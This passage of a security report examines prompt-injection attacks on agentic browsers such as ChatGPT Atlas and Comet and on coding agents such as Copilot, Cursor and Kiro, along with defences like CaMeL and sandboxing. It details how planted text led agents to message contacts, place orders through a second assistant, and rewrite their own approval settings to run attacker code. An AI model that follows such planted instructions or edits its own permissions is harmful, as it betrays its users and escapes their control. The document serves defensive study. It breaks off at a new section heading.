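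In such a case, protection depends on the critic and the confirmation step. The critic should reject forwarding if the user asked only for a summary. But if the user said "deal with my inbox", forwarding a message could be part of the job, and the critic has little information to tell a useful forward from a harmful one. Tasks that cover two sites have a similar weakness. An agent that copies ingredients from a recipe site into a shopping basket must carry data between the sites, and Google's design permits this for any site on the writing list.

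Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule. Once an agent has read from one origin, it may send requests only to that origin, and once it has read from two, it may send none. That would prevent the leak between sites, but it would also block the shopping task. SOPGuard, developed by Wang and colleagues, is less restrictive. It labels data with its origin and asks the user before the agent writes it to a different one. In their tests, it reduced violations to zero and added 2% to 6% to the running time. On a real task, it would still rely on the user to read the warning and refuse the transfer when they should.

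*Prismata* (2026), a research system, adds separation within a single page. It controls which parts the agent can read or act on, so it can treat a stranger's comment differently from the site's own text. It protects only against attacks that need more privileges than the user's task does, so it does not solve the email forwarding problem when the task itself includes sending mail. *SPIDES* (2026) tests its controls under the harsher assumption that the attacker chooses what a model outputs once it has read any untrusted content. A defence that holds under that assumption does not depend on the model recognising an injection.

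Google's first release was also less complete than its design. Parker says the release tracked only the sites on which the agent could both read and act. This is consistent with the Washington tests a few weeks later, in which Chrome with Gemini still read frames from other sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also question how Chrome decides which sites are relevant, and how well that decision withstands malicious input. Parker gives no figures for the gating function or the critic. Google Cloud later wrote that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly", which describes its speed but not how often it recognises one.

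### Old web scams with an agent as the victim

A site can also mislead an agent without planting instructions for it. The 2026 paper *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* argues that earlier work on agentic browsers focused on prompt injection and neglected the social engineering that criminals have long used on people. This criticism is fair for most of the field, although the poisoned memory in the Washington study also needs no injection.

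The paper's threat model covers all the components of a browser and treats the agent as a confused deputy that can't tell a step in its task from a traditional web attack. A fake login box that appears halfway through a purchase can fool people too, but a person may notice that something is odd, while an agent trained to finish the task may fill it in as the next step.

The researchers used this model to derive 20 attacks, some from the web and some specific to language models, and implemented 18 of them. They found that ten web threats can return, often in a stronger form, once untrusted page content can influence an agent. They reproduced 14 of the attacks on four major models from several vendors, which suggests that changing the model would not remove the problem. These figures are counts of attack types and do not measure how likely any one attempt is to succeed.

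The researchers group the results into five types of failure and conclude that developers need to redesign agentic browsers. Site limits like Chrome's would help when a scam sends the agent to an unrelated address, but less when the deceptive element is on a page the agent needs for its task.

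## How ChatGPT Atlas was hardened and what still got through

ChatGPT Atlas, the browser on which the Washington researchers completed their theft between sites, had more protection than most of its rivals. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* calls it the most hardened agentic browser the team had tested, though Zenity sells security for AI agents and so has an interest in showing that even a strong product fails. OpenAI launched Atlas on 21 October 2025 and shut it down on 9 August 2026. In between, OpenAI trained a model to attack the browser, and outside researchers looked for attacks the company had missed.

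### The limits Atlas had at launch

Atlas ran only on macOS, and its agent mode was a preview for paying subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or access other programs and files on the computer. On some sensitive sites, such as banks, the agent paused to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run the agent logged out, without access to their accounts.

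A ban on reading local files protects those files even when an injection succeeds, but Atlas needed access to people's accounts to order their groceries and answer their email. OpenAI warned on launch day that its safeguards "will not stop every attack". Two days later, Fortune (2025) reported that several users had posted successful injections. One injection hid "copy to clipboard" actions in a page's buttons, so an agent that clicked a button could overwrite the user's clipboard.

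### A model trained to attack the browser

OpenAI wanted to find such attacks before outsiders did. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published on 22 December, describes an automated attacker. This is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success. It works in a loop:

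1. The attacker writes a candidate injection, such as an email for the user's inbox.
2. A simulator runs the Atlas agent to see how it would react on meeting that email.
3. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection and runs the simulation again, several times over, before it commits to a final version.
5. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent to ignore the attacks that worked, giving priority to those the current agent fails on.

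The record of the agent's reasoning is much more useful to OpenAI's attacker than a bare "failed", because it shows where the agent began to treat the attack as suspicious or stopped following it. The attacker can then change that part. OpenAI does not disclose this reasoning to outsiders, and it hopes this advantage will keep its own attacker ahead of real ones.

Reinforcement learning also suits long attacks, whose outcome is clear only at the end. OpenAI reports that its attacker could steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports.

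In OpenAI's example, an attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email and sends the resignation letter instead. OpenAI said that after the update, the agent flagged the injection to the user.

The attacks also led to changes outside the model, in monitoring and in the standing instructions Atlas gives the agent. Even so, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advised users to stay logged out where they could, read confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad orders such as "take whatever action is needed".

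How much the training helped is unclear. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes attack success rates for Claude's browser agent. One demonstrated attack no longer works on Atlas, but this is weak evidence of improvement because OpenAI had trained the agent on attacks from the same source. The evidence from outsiders is discouraging, since the Washington theft and the leaks that Wang and colleagues recorded on Atlas both came after the update.

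### BioShocking and the false game

Nine days after the launch, the security company LayerX reported an attack to OpenAI. LayerX later named it BioShocking, after a video game whose hero has been brainwashed to obey orders, and made it public in June 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026).

The user opens a web page containing a puzzle and asks the agent to solve it. The first question is the sum of two and two, and the page accepts only five. The agent works out that the game rewards wrong answers and continues. To win, it has to visit another address, copy the text there and enter it. That address leads to the user's work repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and the text is the login details for a server. By entering them, the agent sends them to the attacker.

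LayerX got this to work on six products: Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. LayerX argues that an agent that has accepted the rules of a game stops treating its actions as real. That is plausible, but LayerX does not describe a comparison with a page that asks for the same text without a game, so it is unclear how much the game contributed. It also gives no success rates, and the stolen details came from a plain text file in a controlled test.

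According to LayerX, only OpenAI fixed the problem. Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not respond. LayerX suggests that an agent should ask the user before reading data from any site where they are logged in. This would have stopped the attack at GitHub, regardless of what the agent had concluded about the game.

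### A WhatsApp message that spreads itself

Zenity reported two more attacks on Atlas to OpenAI on 11 January 2026 and presented them in August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. The attacks were part of a larger study that covered more than 20 security issues in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity.

The first attack began with a comment under a popular post on X. A user reading the thread asked Atlas to sign them up for the newsletter mentioned there, and the comment led the agent to a website the researchers had built. The site presented a series of tasks as steps in the sign-up. One was to open WhatsApp Web, where the user was already logged in. Atlas read the contact list and sent a message to everyone on it.

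According to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*, the message asked each recipient to sign up for the newsletter too. If a recipient passed that request to a vulnerable agent, the agent would send the message to the recipient's own contacts, who would receive it from someone they knew. Zenity showed one round of this. Further spread would depend on how many recipients used such an agent, and probably few used Atlas.

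Zenity calls the technique "intent collision". The planted text makes the attacker's task look like part of the user's request, instead of telling the agent to drop that request. The agent can then pursue both without detecting a conflict, so a model trained to ignore commands that contradict its user may still follow the planted text.

Four defences stood in the way:

- A classifier, a model that sorts content into categories, looked for malicious pages. It stopped the researchers' first, plainly written site.
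- A second classifier looked for the typical wording of prompt injections.
- A third check halted the agent on its way to WhatsApp, which it treated as a sensitive site.
- Atlas's standing instructions told the model to ask the user before sending a message.

The researchers got past the first two defences by rewording and rearranging the planted text. The third was a judgement about whether the user wanted the action, and they got past it with a better cover story. The fourth was only a sentence in the model's context, though it looked like an approval prompt, so planted text posing as the user's consent was enough to cancel it. Atlas kept its warning colour on screen while it sent the messages.

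An approval prompt enforced by the harness would have been harder to bypass, because the harness would wait for a real click from the user, which text on a page can't fake. For the attack to succeed, the user would have had to approve a WhatsApp message while expecting a newsletter subscription, and many people would notice the difference.

### The purchase Atlas refused to complete

The second attack started the same way and led Atlas to Amazon. Atlas put a tablet in the basket and changed the delivery address to the researchers' own. Then it stopped at the button that places the order.

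The researchers tried for a couple of days to get Atlas past this point with prompts, but failed. They concluded that the block was a fixed rule in Atlas's code, unlike the four defences in the WhatsApp attack. So they had Atlas open a chat with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and ask it to place the order. Rufus can buy what is in a customer's basket, and the request came from the customer's account. Rufus placed the order without any injection, but wrongly replied that an Xbox would arrive on Monday. SC Media (2026) reported that the researchers had persuaded Rufus to swap a cheap item for an Xbox, but in Zenity's own account, Rufus was simply mistaken about the order.

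OpenAI's rule covered one button, but the site offered a second way to buy. A browser maker can't easily list every way to make a purchase on every site, particularly as shops add assistants that take orders in ordinary language. Site limits like Chrome's might have stopped both attacks earlier, since signing up for a newsletter requires neither Amazon nor WhatsApp. Amazon could also have asked the customer to confirm any order to a new address somewhere other than the browser, such as on their phone.

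OpenAI acknowledged the report in February. Zenity says there is no patch, because the attacks use the browser as OpenAI designed it. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* (2026), said the company had deployed an update earlier in the year "to address the issue". The update may have stopped the pages Zenity sent in without stopping the technique. Neither company has published a new test that would show whether the technique still works.

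### Comet, Claude, Edge and Chrome

Zenity found the other products easier to compromise, and several of its attacks reached beyond the browser. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* summarises them.

| Product | What the attacks achieved | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Comet | Read local files, took over a password vault, gained full control of the computer | Blocked access to local files; Zenity got round the block twice |
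| Claude in Chrome | Copied Gmail messages, shared a whole Google Drive, took over Slack, X and Claude accounts | Classed the reports as "informative" |
| Edge with Copilot | Leaked the browsing history, corrupted a database on the user's computer | Did not patch every flaw |
| Chrome with Gemini | Deleted servers in an Amazon cloud account, gained control of the computer | Patched every reported flaw and paid a $1,000 bounty |

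The password vault attack on Comet began with a calendar invitation that looked like a real meeting request. When the user asked the agent to accept it, hidden instructions sent the agent to the attacker's site and from there to 1Password, a password manager the user had left unlocked. The agent changed the account's settings, which gave the attacker every password and locked the owner out.

The attack on Claude required only an email and a request to summarise the inbox. To take over other accounts, the attacker requested a sign-in code or a password reset, and the agent took the code from Gmail, much as Comet's assistant had done in Brave's demonstration. Zenity says this worked even when the user had set Claude to ask before acting. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* described the flaws as still unpatched in August, at least seven months after Zenity reported them.

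A website can also plant false entries in the user's browsing history, and an agent that consults the history treats them as facts about the user. This attack led Gemini to delete the servers, and it led the Atlas agent to give the attacker access to a private GitHub repository.

SC Media reports that the vendors other than Google said they could not reproduce some of the flaws, did not think them worth fixing or had seen them before, but it does not say which company gave which answer. Google patched the flaws Zenity had found, although CTech quotes Zenity's co-founder, Michael Bargury, as saying that "this is not a bug we can patch away". Bargury's claim is about attacks that nobody has found yet, and Comet offers some support for it. Perplexity blocked Comet's agent from opening local files, but Zenity twice reached them by writing the address in a form that the filter did not cover.

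### Why OpenAI closed Atlas

OpenAI announced the closure on 9 July 2026, six months after Zenity's report and four weeks before the Black Hat talk. OpenAI did not say that security was the reason, though the timing may suggest it. In BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026), James Sun, who announced the decision for OpenAI, says that persuading people to change browsers proved much harder than adding features to the browser they already used. He also says that building a new browser did not use the company's strengths, which he sees as its models and agents. OpenAI never released the Windows, iOS and Android versions it had promised at launch.

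OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, a help page for people who still used Atlas, mentions security only as a reason to stop using it. A browser needs constant security maintenance, and a discontinued one may stop receiving it.

OpenAI moved the browsing features into other ChatGPT products. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ChatGPT desktop app gained a built-in browser that can log in to accounts and download files, and that OpenAI added a cloud browser that runs agents on its own servers. An updated ChatGPT extension works inside Chrome. *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (Engadget, 2026) therefore treats the closure as a change of strategy rather than a retreat.

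The risks of Atlas remain in the products that now have its features. OpenAI says the protections it built for Atlas extend to the browser in the ChatGPT app. But at least one original limit is gone. The Atlas agent could not download files at launch, and the new browser can. The extension also works in the browser where people already do their banking and read their email.

### Limiting what injected text can cause

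OpenAI's automated attacker improves the model's judgement, but training cannot guarantee that the agent will refuse the next planted instruction. The other approach, which David C recommends, is to limit the harm a fooled model can do.

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, most of them at Google, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It develops an earlier proposal of Willison's to divide the work between two models. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. An ordinary agent would read the meeting notes and then decide what to do, so a sentence planted in the notes could change its mind. CaMeL separates the two:

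1. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the notes. It writes a short program: find the notes, extract Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document, send it.
2. A quarantined model reads the notes and extracts the address and the name. It has no tools, so it can't act on anything it reads.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels every value with its source and with the people allowed to see it, and the labels follow the value through each later step.
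4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the call would break the policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

Planted text can't add a step, because the program is written before any model reads the notes. It can still supply false data. If an attacker has edited the notes to give his own address as Bob's, the program will try to send the document to the attacker. The labels let the interpreter detect that the address came from a file other people can edit, and that the address's owner has no right to the document.

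The WhatsApp attack would have failed because a program written from the request to join a newsletter would have had no step that opens WhatsApp. The resignation letter attack would also have failed, because a request for an out-of-office reply gives the planner no reason to write to the chief executive.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat, with planted prompt injections. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks (67% in an earlier version of the paper) with what the paper calls provable security, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive.

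CaMeL's provable guarantee covers only the policy. Someone has to write a policy for each tool, and a loose one will let harmful calls through, while a strict one will interrupt the user so often that they may start approving everything. CaMeL also does not stop an email from making its own summary false, because a false summary does not break any rule about where data may go.

Limits enforced by ordinary software can also have bugs, as Perplexity's file filter did. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes a flaw, since patched, that let crafted content bypass restrictions meant to keep chat data from leaking. Engineers can at least fix such a bug by correcting the code, but they can't fix a model's susceptibility to a plausible cover story that way.

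A browser is also a harder setting than AgentDojo, where each tool is a well-defined function such as "send email". A browser agent often can't choose its next click until it has seen the page, so the privileged model can't write the whole program in advance. Some requests, such as "do what my landlord's email asks", deliberately let someone else's text determine the plan. For these requests, a developer could only restrict the sites and kinds of action in advance, and would have to rely on the model's training for everything within those limits.

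## How Copilot, Cursor and Kiro were made to rewrite their own settings

A harness often stores its permissions in a text file on the programmer's computer, and a coding agent's main job is editing text files. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers exploited this in GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Amazon's Kiro. Text written by an attacker led the agent to change a settings file, and the change made the attacker's code run without the developer's approval.

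### What a coding agent can do

Copilot's agent works inside VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Cursor and Kiro are separate editors based on VS Code, so they share many of its features and settings files. In all three, the harness gives the model tools to read files, write files and run commands in a terminal, so the agent can change code across a project, install the libraries it needs and run the tests.

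The agent's commands run under the developer's account, so by default they can do whatever the developer can. That usually includes reading source code and passwords, logging in to company servers with the developer's keys, and installing a program that keeps running after the editor closes.

Vendors therefore make their agents ask for approval before risky actions, such as running an unfamiliar command. Writing a project file looks less risky, and approving every edit would be tedious, so Copilot and Kiro let their agents write project files without asking. This is reasonable for most files, but some files control what the editor runs.

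### Copilot and the setting that turned off approval

Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post on a security researcher's blog, describes the flaw listed as CVE-2025-53773 (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities). The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker plants instructions in something the developer will ask Copilot about, such as a source file, a web page or a bug report.
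2. Copilot follows them and adds a line to the project's VS Code settings file. Its writing tool saves the change to disk at once, without showing it to the developer for review.
3. The new line switches on an experimental feature that approves every tool call automatically.
4. Copilot runs the attacker's command in the terminal. No prompt appears, because the agent has just turned the prompts off.

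The first demonstration opened the calculator, a traditional harmless way to prove that an attacker can run code. Another made Copilot download malware that connected the computer to a remote control server. A version with instructions written in invisible characters also worked, but less reliably, since models often refused to follow them and VS Code usually displays a warning about such characters.

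The blog's author reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it, and two other researchers had found it independently, which suggests it was not hard to find. Microsoft fixed it in August. According to Maloyan and Namiot, the fix requires users to explicitly enable automatic approval. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation in an August assessment included in MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025).

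The fix may have been incomplete. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, a page that tracks discussion of the flaw, quotes a researcher's post from November 2025. He says he had bypassed the fix and that Microsoft had just released another, under the number CVE-2025-64660.

### Cursor and the edit that took effect before approval

Cursor can connect to services such as Slack, a workplace chat program, through small programs called MCP servers. It lists these servers in a file called mcp.json, along with the command that starts each one, so anyone who can add an entry to the file can add a command for Cursor to run.

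*When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes how an attacker could do this with a chat message. Abu works for Aim Labs, the research arm of a company that sells protection for AI agents, and the company named the flaw CurXecute. If the victim has connected Cursor to Slack, the attacker can post a message in a public channel. When the victim later asks Cursor to summarise their messages, Cursor reads the attacker's message and follows its instruction to "improve" mcp.json by adding a server.

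Cursor presented the change as a suggestion that the developer could accept or reject, but it had already written the edit to disk. It also started any new server in the file immediately, without asking for confirmation. The attacker's command therefore ran before the developer could reject the edit. In the demonstration, the command only created an empty file.

Aim Labs reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor's developers merged a patch the next day. The fix reached users in version 1.3 on 29 July, according to The Hacker News, which gives the flaw's severity as 8.6 out of 10. In its advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek, Cursor says an attacker could chain the flaw with "a separate prompt injection vulnerability". This is accurate but makes the attack sound harder than it is, because an agent that reads a public chat channel will regularly read text from strangers.

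*CVE-2025-54136* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a related flaw in Cursor's handling of MCP lists that colleagues share through a code repository. Once a developer had approved a harmless entry, an attacker who could edit the repository could replace its command with a malicious one. Cursor would run the new command without asking again, because the approval in effect applied only to the entry's name.

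### Kiro and a fault that came back

Researchers reported this kind of fault in Kiro three times, first on 15 July 2025, the day Amazon released the editor. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes two ways a comment in a source file could lead Kiro to run an attacker's code. In one, the agent edited the list of commands that Kiro could run without asking so that it covered every command. In the other, the agent added a malicious MCP server, which started as soon as Kiro saved the settings file.

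Amazon's cloud division, AWS, released a fix within about three weeks. According to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), the new version asked users to confirm these actions if they had chosen Supervised mode. But Kiro's documentation lists Autopilot as the default mode, so by AWS's description the fix did not add a confirmation for developers who kept the default.

In February 2026, two teams reported new versions of the fault within ten days of each other. Cymulate, which sells attack-simulation software, reported the one that became CVE-2026-10591. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026), in *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor*, used a VS Code feature that runs chosen tasks whenever a developer opens a project, for example to start a test server. The editor reads these tasks from the project's `.vscode/tasks.json` file. Text planted in project documentation or on a web page led Kiro to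 write a task containing the attacker's command to this file without asking first. The command ran the next time the developer opened the project.

VS Code and the editors based on it prompt developers only once to confirm that they trust a project before its tasks can run. Here the project was harmless when the developer trusted it, and the agent added the malicious task afterwards. If the developer then shares the changed project, the task can reach colleagues too.

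AWS reported on 2 June that Kiro version 0.11 fixes the flaw and that older versions have no workaround (*CVE-2026-10591*, 2026). Kalendarov and colleagues report that Kiro now requires approval before the agent changes files of this kind.

The other February report, Fishbein's *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (2026), again concerned Kiro's MCP list. Fishbein hid instructions in tiny white text on a page that looked like technical documentation. After the developer asked Kiro to fetch the page and approved the fetch, Kiro added a server to its list and started it. The server sent the computer's name and the username to the researchers every ten seconds. Sometimes Kiro displayed a pop-up asking the user to approve the changed list, but it reloaded the list whatever the user answered.

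Fishbein reports that the attack worked within one or two attempts. However, the developer in the demonstration asked Kiro to fetch the page "and follow the instructions", which gave the page more authority than a request for a summary would. Developers do make such requests, because installation guides consist of instructions, but the demonstration does not show how often the attack would work without that phrase. AWS said in April 2026 that it had fixed the flaw, and Fishbein confirmed the fix in version 0.11.130. Amazon did not assign it a CVE number, so a company that tracks risks by CVE could easily overlook the flaw.

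### Permissions the agent can edit

A permission setting does not restrain an agent that can edit it. In some of these attacks, the agent edited a rule limiting what it could do, such as Copilot's approval setting or Kiro's list of trusted commands. In others, it edited a list of programs that the editor starts automatically. The second kind is easier for a vendor to miss because the agent never asks to run a command. It only writes a file, and the editor then runs the programs listed there.

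Embrace The Red points out that an agent could also alter its own settings without an attacker, either by error or because the change helps it complete a task.

Cursor's CVE-2026-26268 differs from the three main cases because Git runs the attacker's code as part of its normal operation. Git, which most developers use to record changes to their code, can run small scripts called hooks at set moments, such as just before it saves a change. It normally keeps these hooks in a folder inside the project. If an agent can write a hook, the next routine Git command will run it, so the attacker doesn't need the editor to load a new setting. A vendor that protected only its own settings files would leave this route open.

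Kalendarov and colleagues found that on Windows, the command-line versions of Copilot and Google's Gemini, along with OpenAI's Codex app, looked for Git in the project folder before looking in the system's own folders. If a downloaded project contained an attacker's program named git.exe, the tool ran it. Copilot did so before asking whether the developer trusted the folder.

OpenAI closed the report, reasoning that an attacker who can replace git.exe remotely already has access to the system. That would be true of the real Git program, but here the attacker only has to put a file into a project that someone downloads. GitHub paid a bounty but rated the flaw as low severity and did not commit to a fix. Google accepted the report of the flaw in its own product as valid, but had not released a patch when Cymulate published its findings.

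### The AIShellJack experiment

Each of these disclosures shows that an attack is possible. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often Cursor and Copilot follow planted instructions when automatic approval is switched on, the state that the Copilot attack creates.

The AIShellJack test system has 314 malicious instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers use. The researchers took the commands from an open library for testing security software. They rewrote the descriptions to remove words such as "steal", then planted each instruction in a coding-rules file like those developers download from the internet. The system opened a real project in the editor, prompted the agent to tidy up the code according to the rules, and logged every command the agent ran.

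| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically by Cursor | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

These figures come from one TypeScript project. Across five projects, the figure for Cursor's automatic mode ranged from 66.9% to 84.1%. The paper also gives 73.9% for Cursor with Gemini in a different table, without explaining the discrepancy.

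These rates date from mid-2025, and newer versions have since replaced both the models and the editors. The difference between editors is more likely to remain relevant. Gemini obeyed far more often in Cursor than in Copilot. It also obeyed more often than the other named model in Cursor, but less often in Copilot. The harness around a model evidently has a large effect, so testing the model alone would not predict how safe the product is.

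Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a command that partly matched the intended one, even if it did not complete the malicious action. When two of them checked a sample by hand, the agent had fully carried out the action in 89.6% of the attacks counted as successful. They ran each test only once.

The agents also came up with some commands themselves. When one instruction described a search for cloud passwords, Cursor searched the entire disk, then narrowed the search to users' home folders and listed the contents of a likely folder. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know how the victim's computer is organised, because the agent can work it out.

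In a smaller test of 20 attacks on Cursor, the developer's request made little difference. Between 15 and 19 attacks succeeded whether the developer asked for tidier code or a rewritten introduction to the project. The attacker's wording mattered much more. Fifteen attacks succeeded with the original wording, but none did after the researchers removed the heading that presented the command as a compulsory step. The models therefore had some resistance to instructions without such a heading.

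A 2026 follow-up, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, calls the problem a fundamental architectural flaw rather than a bug in one product. Similar results across programming languages and models support this, although the experiment covered only two editors.

### What a review of 78 studies can show

In their January 2026 review of 78 studies, Maloyan and Namiot conclude that trying to detect planted text before the model reads it mostly fails. They say that adaptive attackers, who change the attack after seeing how the defence responds, succeed over 85% of the time against state-of-the-art defences. They also say that most of the 18 defences they examined stop fewer than half of sophisticated adaptive attacks.

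These figures are less well supported than the number 78 suggests. Maloyan and Namiot took their success rates mainly from three sources and did not repeat any experiments. Their main evidence on adaptive attackers is a table of six injection detectors. The detectors' self-reported failure rates were all below 12%, but adaptive attackers got past them 78% to 93% of the time, with rates above 85% for only three of the six. The paper also gives inconsistent totals for what it covers, with 18 defences and 42 attack techniques in the abstract but 12 and 31 in the list of contributions.

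Maloyan and Namiot misreport the AIShellJack results. They write that data theft was the most successful kind of attack, at 84%, and that attempts to keep long-term access were the least successful, at 41%. In Liu and colleagues' results, data theft was the least successful kind, averaging 55.6%, while attempts to keep access averaged 62.7%. The 84% and 41% figures are the highest and lowest success rates across the tested set-ups, not rates for kinds of attack.

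Even with perfect copying, the pooled rates would not be comparable. Liu and colleagues tried each malicious instruction once, with fixed wording, while an adaptive attacker may make hundreds of attempts and need only one to work. Two rates near 85% from such different tests are weak evidence of which product is safer, and neither is the chance that a particular developer will suffer an attack.

The table supports the narrower conclusion that a detector which catches nearly every attack in a fixed collection may catch few from someone trying to evade it. But the three attacks on the agents' settings did not depend on a detector failing, and a vendor could have blocked them without recognising the planted text.

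### What would have stopped the three attacks

The table compares the main defences against the attacks as the researchers demonstrated them. The entries are inferred from how each attack worked, not from tests.

| Defence | Copilot | Cursor (CurXecute) | Kiro (CVE-2026-10591) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt before the agent runs a command | No, the attack turned it off | No, the editor started the command | No, the editor started the command |
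| Prompt before the agent writes to a settings file | Yes, if the user refused | Yes, if the user refused | Yes, if the user refused |
| Settings file the agent cannot write to | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox around the agent's terminal only | Would limit the damage | No | No |
| Sandbox around the whole editor | Would limit the damage | Would limit the damage | Would limit the damage |
| Network limits on all the code that runs | Could block theft and downloads | Could block theft and downloads | Could block theft and downloads |

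An approval prompt protects the user only if it shows what will change and the harness waits for the answer. Cursor and Kiro did not wait when their MCP lists changed. In Fishbein's demonstration, Kiro reported that it had written a file but did not show the contents.

Even a well-designed approval prompt depends on the user's attention. GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin, quoted in The Stack, argues that developers still need to monitor the model's actions carefully because even the most resistant model he tested could be reliably tricked. But each extra prompt makes users less likely to read carefully. Liu and colleagues say that developers frequently turn on automatic approval to work faster, but the researchers did not measure how often this happens or how many people approve prompts without reading them.

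Kiro now has several ways to reduce approval prompts. Developers can approve a pattern of commands in advance. According to Kiro's *Permissions*, the harness splits combined commands and checks each part against these patterns, so permission to run a test does not also cover a second command joined to it. A newer option, which Kiro's *Changelog* calls "Approve for me", uses a model to approve actions it classifies as safe, block those it classifies as unsafe and ask the user about the rest. This should reduce fatigue, but it again relies on a judgement that an attacker may be able to influence, as Zenity did with the check that guarded WhatsApp in Atlas.

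Kiro now blocks its agent from writing to the folders that hold the agent's permissions and MCP list, whatever the user's settings allow. On a developer's own computer, changes to the .vscode folder and to Git's folder always need the user's approval. Kiro also keeps its list of trusted projects outside the projects themselves, so a downloaded project can't mark itself as trusted. These rules would have stopped all three attacks or at least shown them to the user, and they also address the Git route.

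Making a complete list of the files to protect is difficult. In 2025, Embrace The Red warned Microsoft that Copilot could write to tasks.json, the file behind the Kiro flaw reported in February 2026. It also warned that one agent could edit the settings of another agent in the same project. A vendor that protects only its own files would not prevent this. Instruction files raise a similar problem because they steer the agent without containing commands.

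Ordinary source code is even harder to protect, because the agent has to be able to edit it. Liu and colleagues tested this by telling Cursor to put the malicious commands into the project's main program instead of running them directly in the terminal. In 277 of 314 tests, the program ended up containing malicious code. The developer would run it during normal work, without an approval prompt from the agent.

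A sandbox can limit the harm from such code if it covers whatever runs the code. Some sandboxes restrict only the commands that the agent runs in its terminal. Such a sandbox could have contained the Copilot attack if the agent could not also edit the sandbox's settings. In the Cursor and Kiro attacks, the editor itself started the malicious program outside the agent's terminal, where such a sandbox does not apply. Cymulate found that the Codex app also ran the planted git.exe outside its sandbox.

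Kalendarov and colleagues recommend running the whole tool in an isolated environment, such as a temporary virtual machine, with no access to the developer's keys or cloud accounts. The attacker's code would still run, but it could reach only the project and whatever else the developer had put inside. This protection ends if the developer later opens the altered project outside that environment, where a planted task or Git hook could run with full privileges. Isolation is also inconvenient for work that needs real passwords, such as publishing software, which many companies have agents do in build pipelines.

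Network limits apply later in the attack. A rule that allowed connections only to approved addresses could have stopped Fishbein's server from reporting back and Copilot from downloading malware, but it would not have stopped a command that deletes files. Kiro's network rules apply only to commands in its local sandbox, so they may not cover a program that the editor starts outside it. If the developer needs Slack for work, the rule has to allow it, and an attacker could then use Slack to receive stolen data, much as Brave used a Reddit reply in the Comet attack.

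## How a GitHub issue can steal secrets from a build pipeline

A build pipeline is a set of automated jobs that test and publish a program. Many projects run theirs on GitHub Actions, a service that can start a job when someone changes the code, when a member of the public posts a message in the project's repository, or at a set time. GitHub then runs the job's commands on a temporary machine.

Some jobs need secrets. A job that publishes a new version needs a token, which is a long password for programs, to show the package registry that it acts for the project. A job that labels bug reports needs a token that lets it change the repository. If the job runs an agent, it also needs the key that bills the project's account for using the model.

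Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue on a public project to report a bug or ask for a feature, or open a pull request to propose a change to the code. Answering these takes maintainers a lot of time, so some put an agent in the pipeline to sort issues or review proposed code.

This agent differs from one on a developer's desktop in two ways that help an attacker. First, it reads text from strangers, and opening an issue is often enough to start it, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for a victim to ask for a summary. Second, no one is there to answer an approval prompt, so the harness needs rules set in advance for which tool calls to allow.

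### Clinejection: from an issue title to a published package

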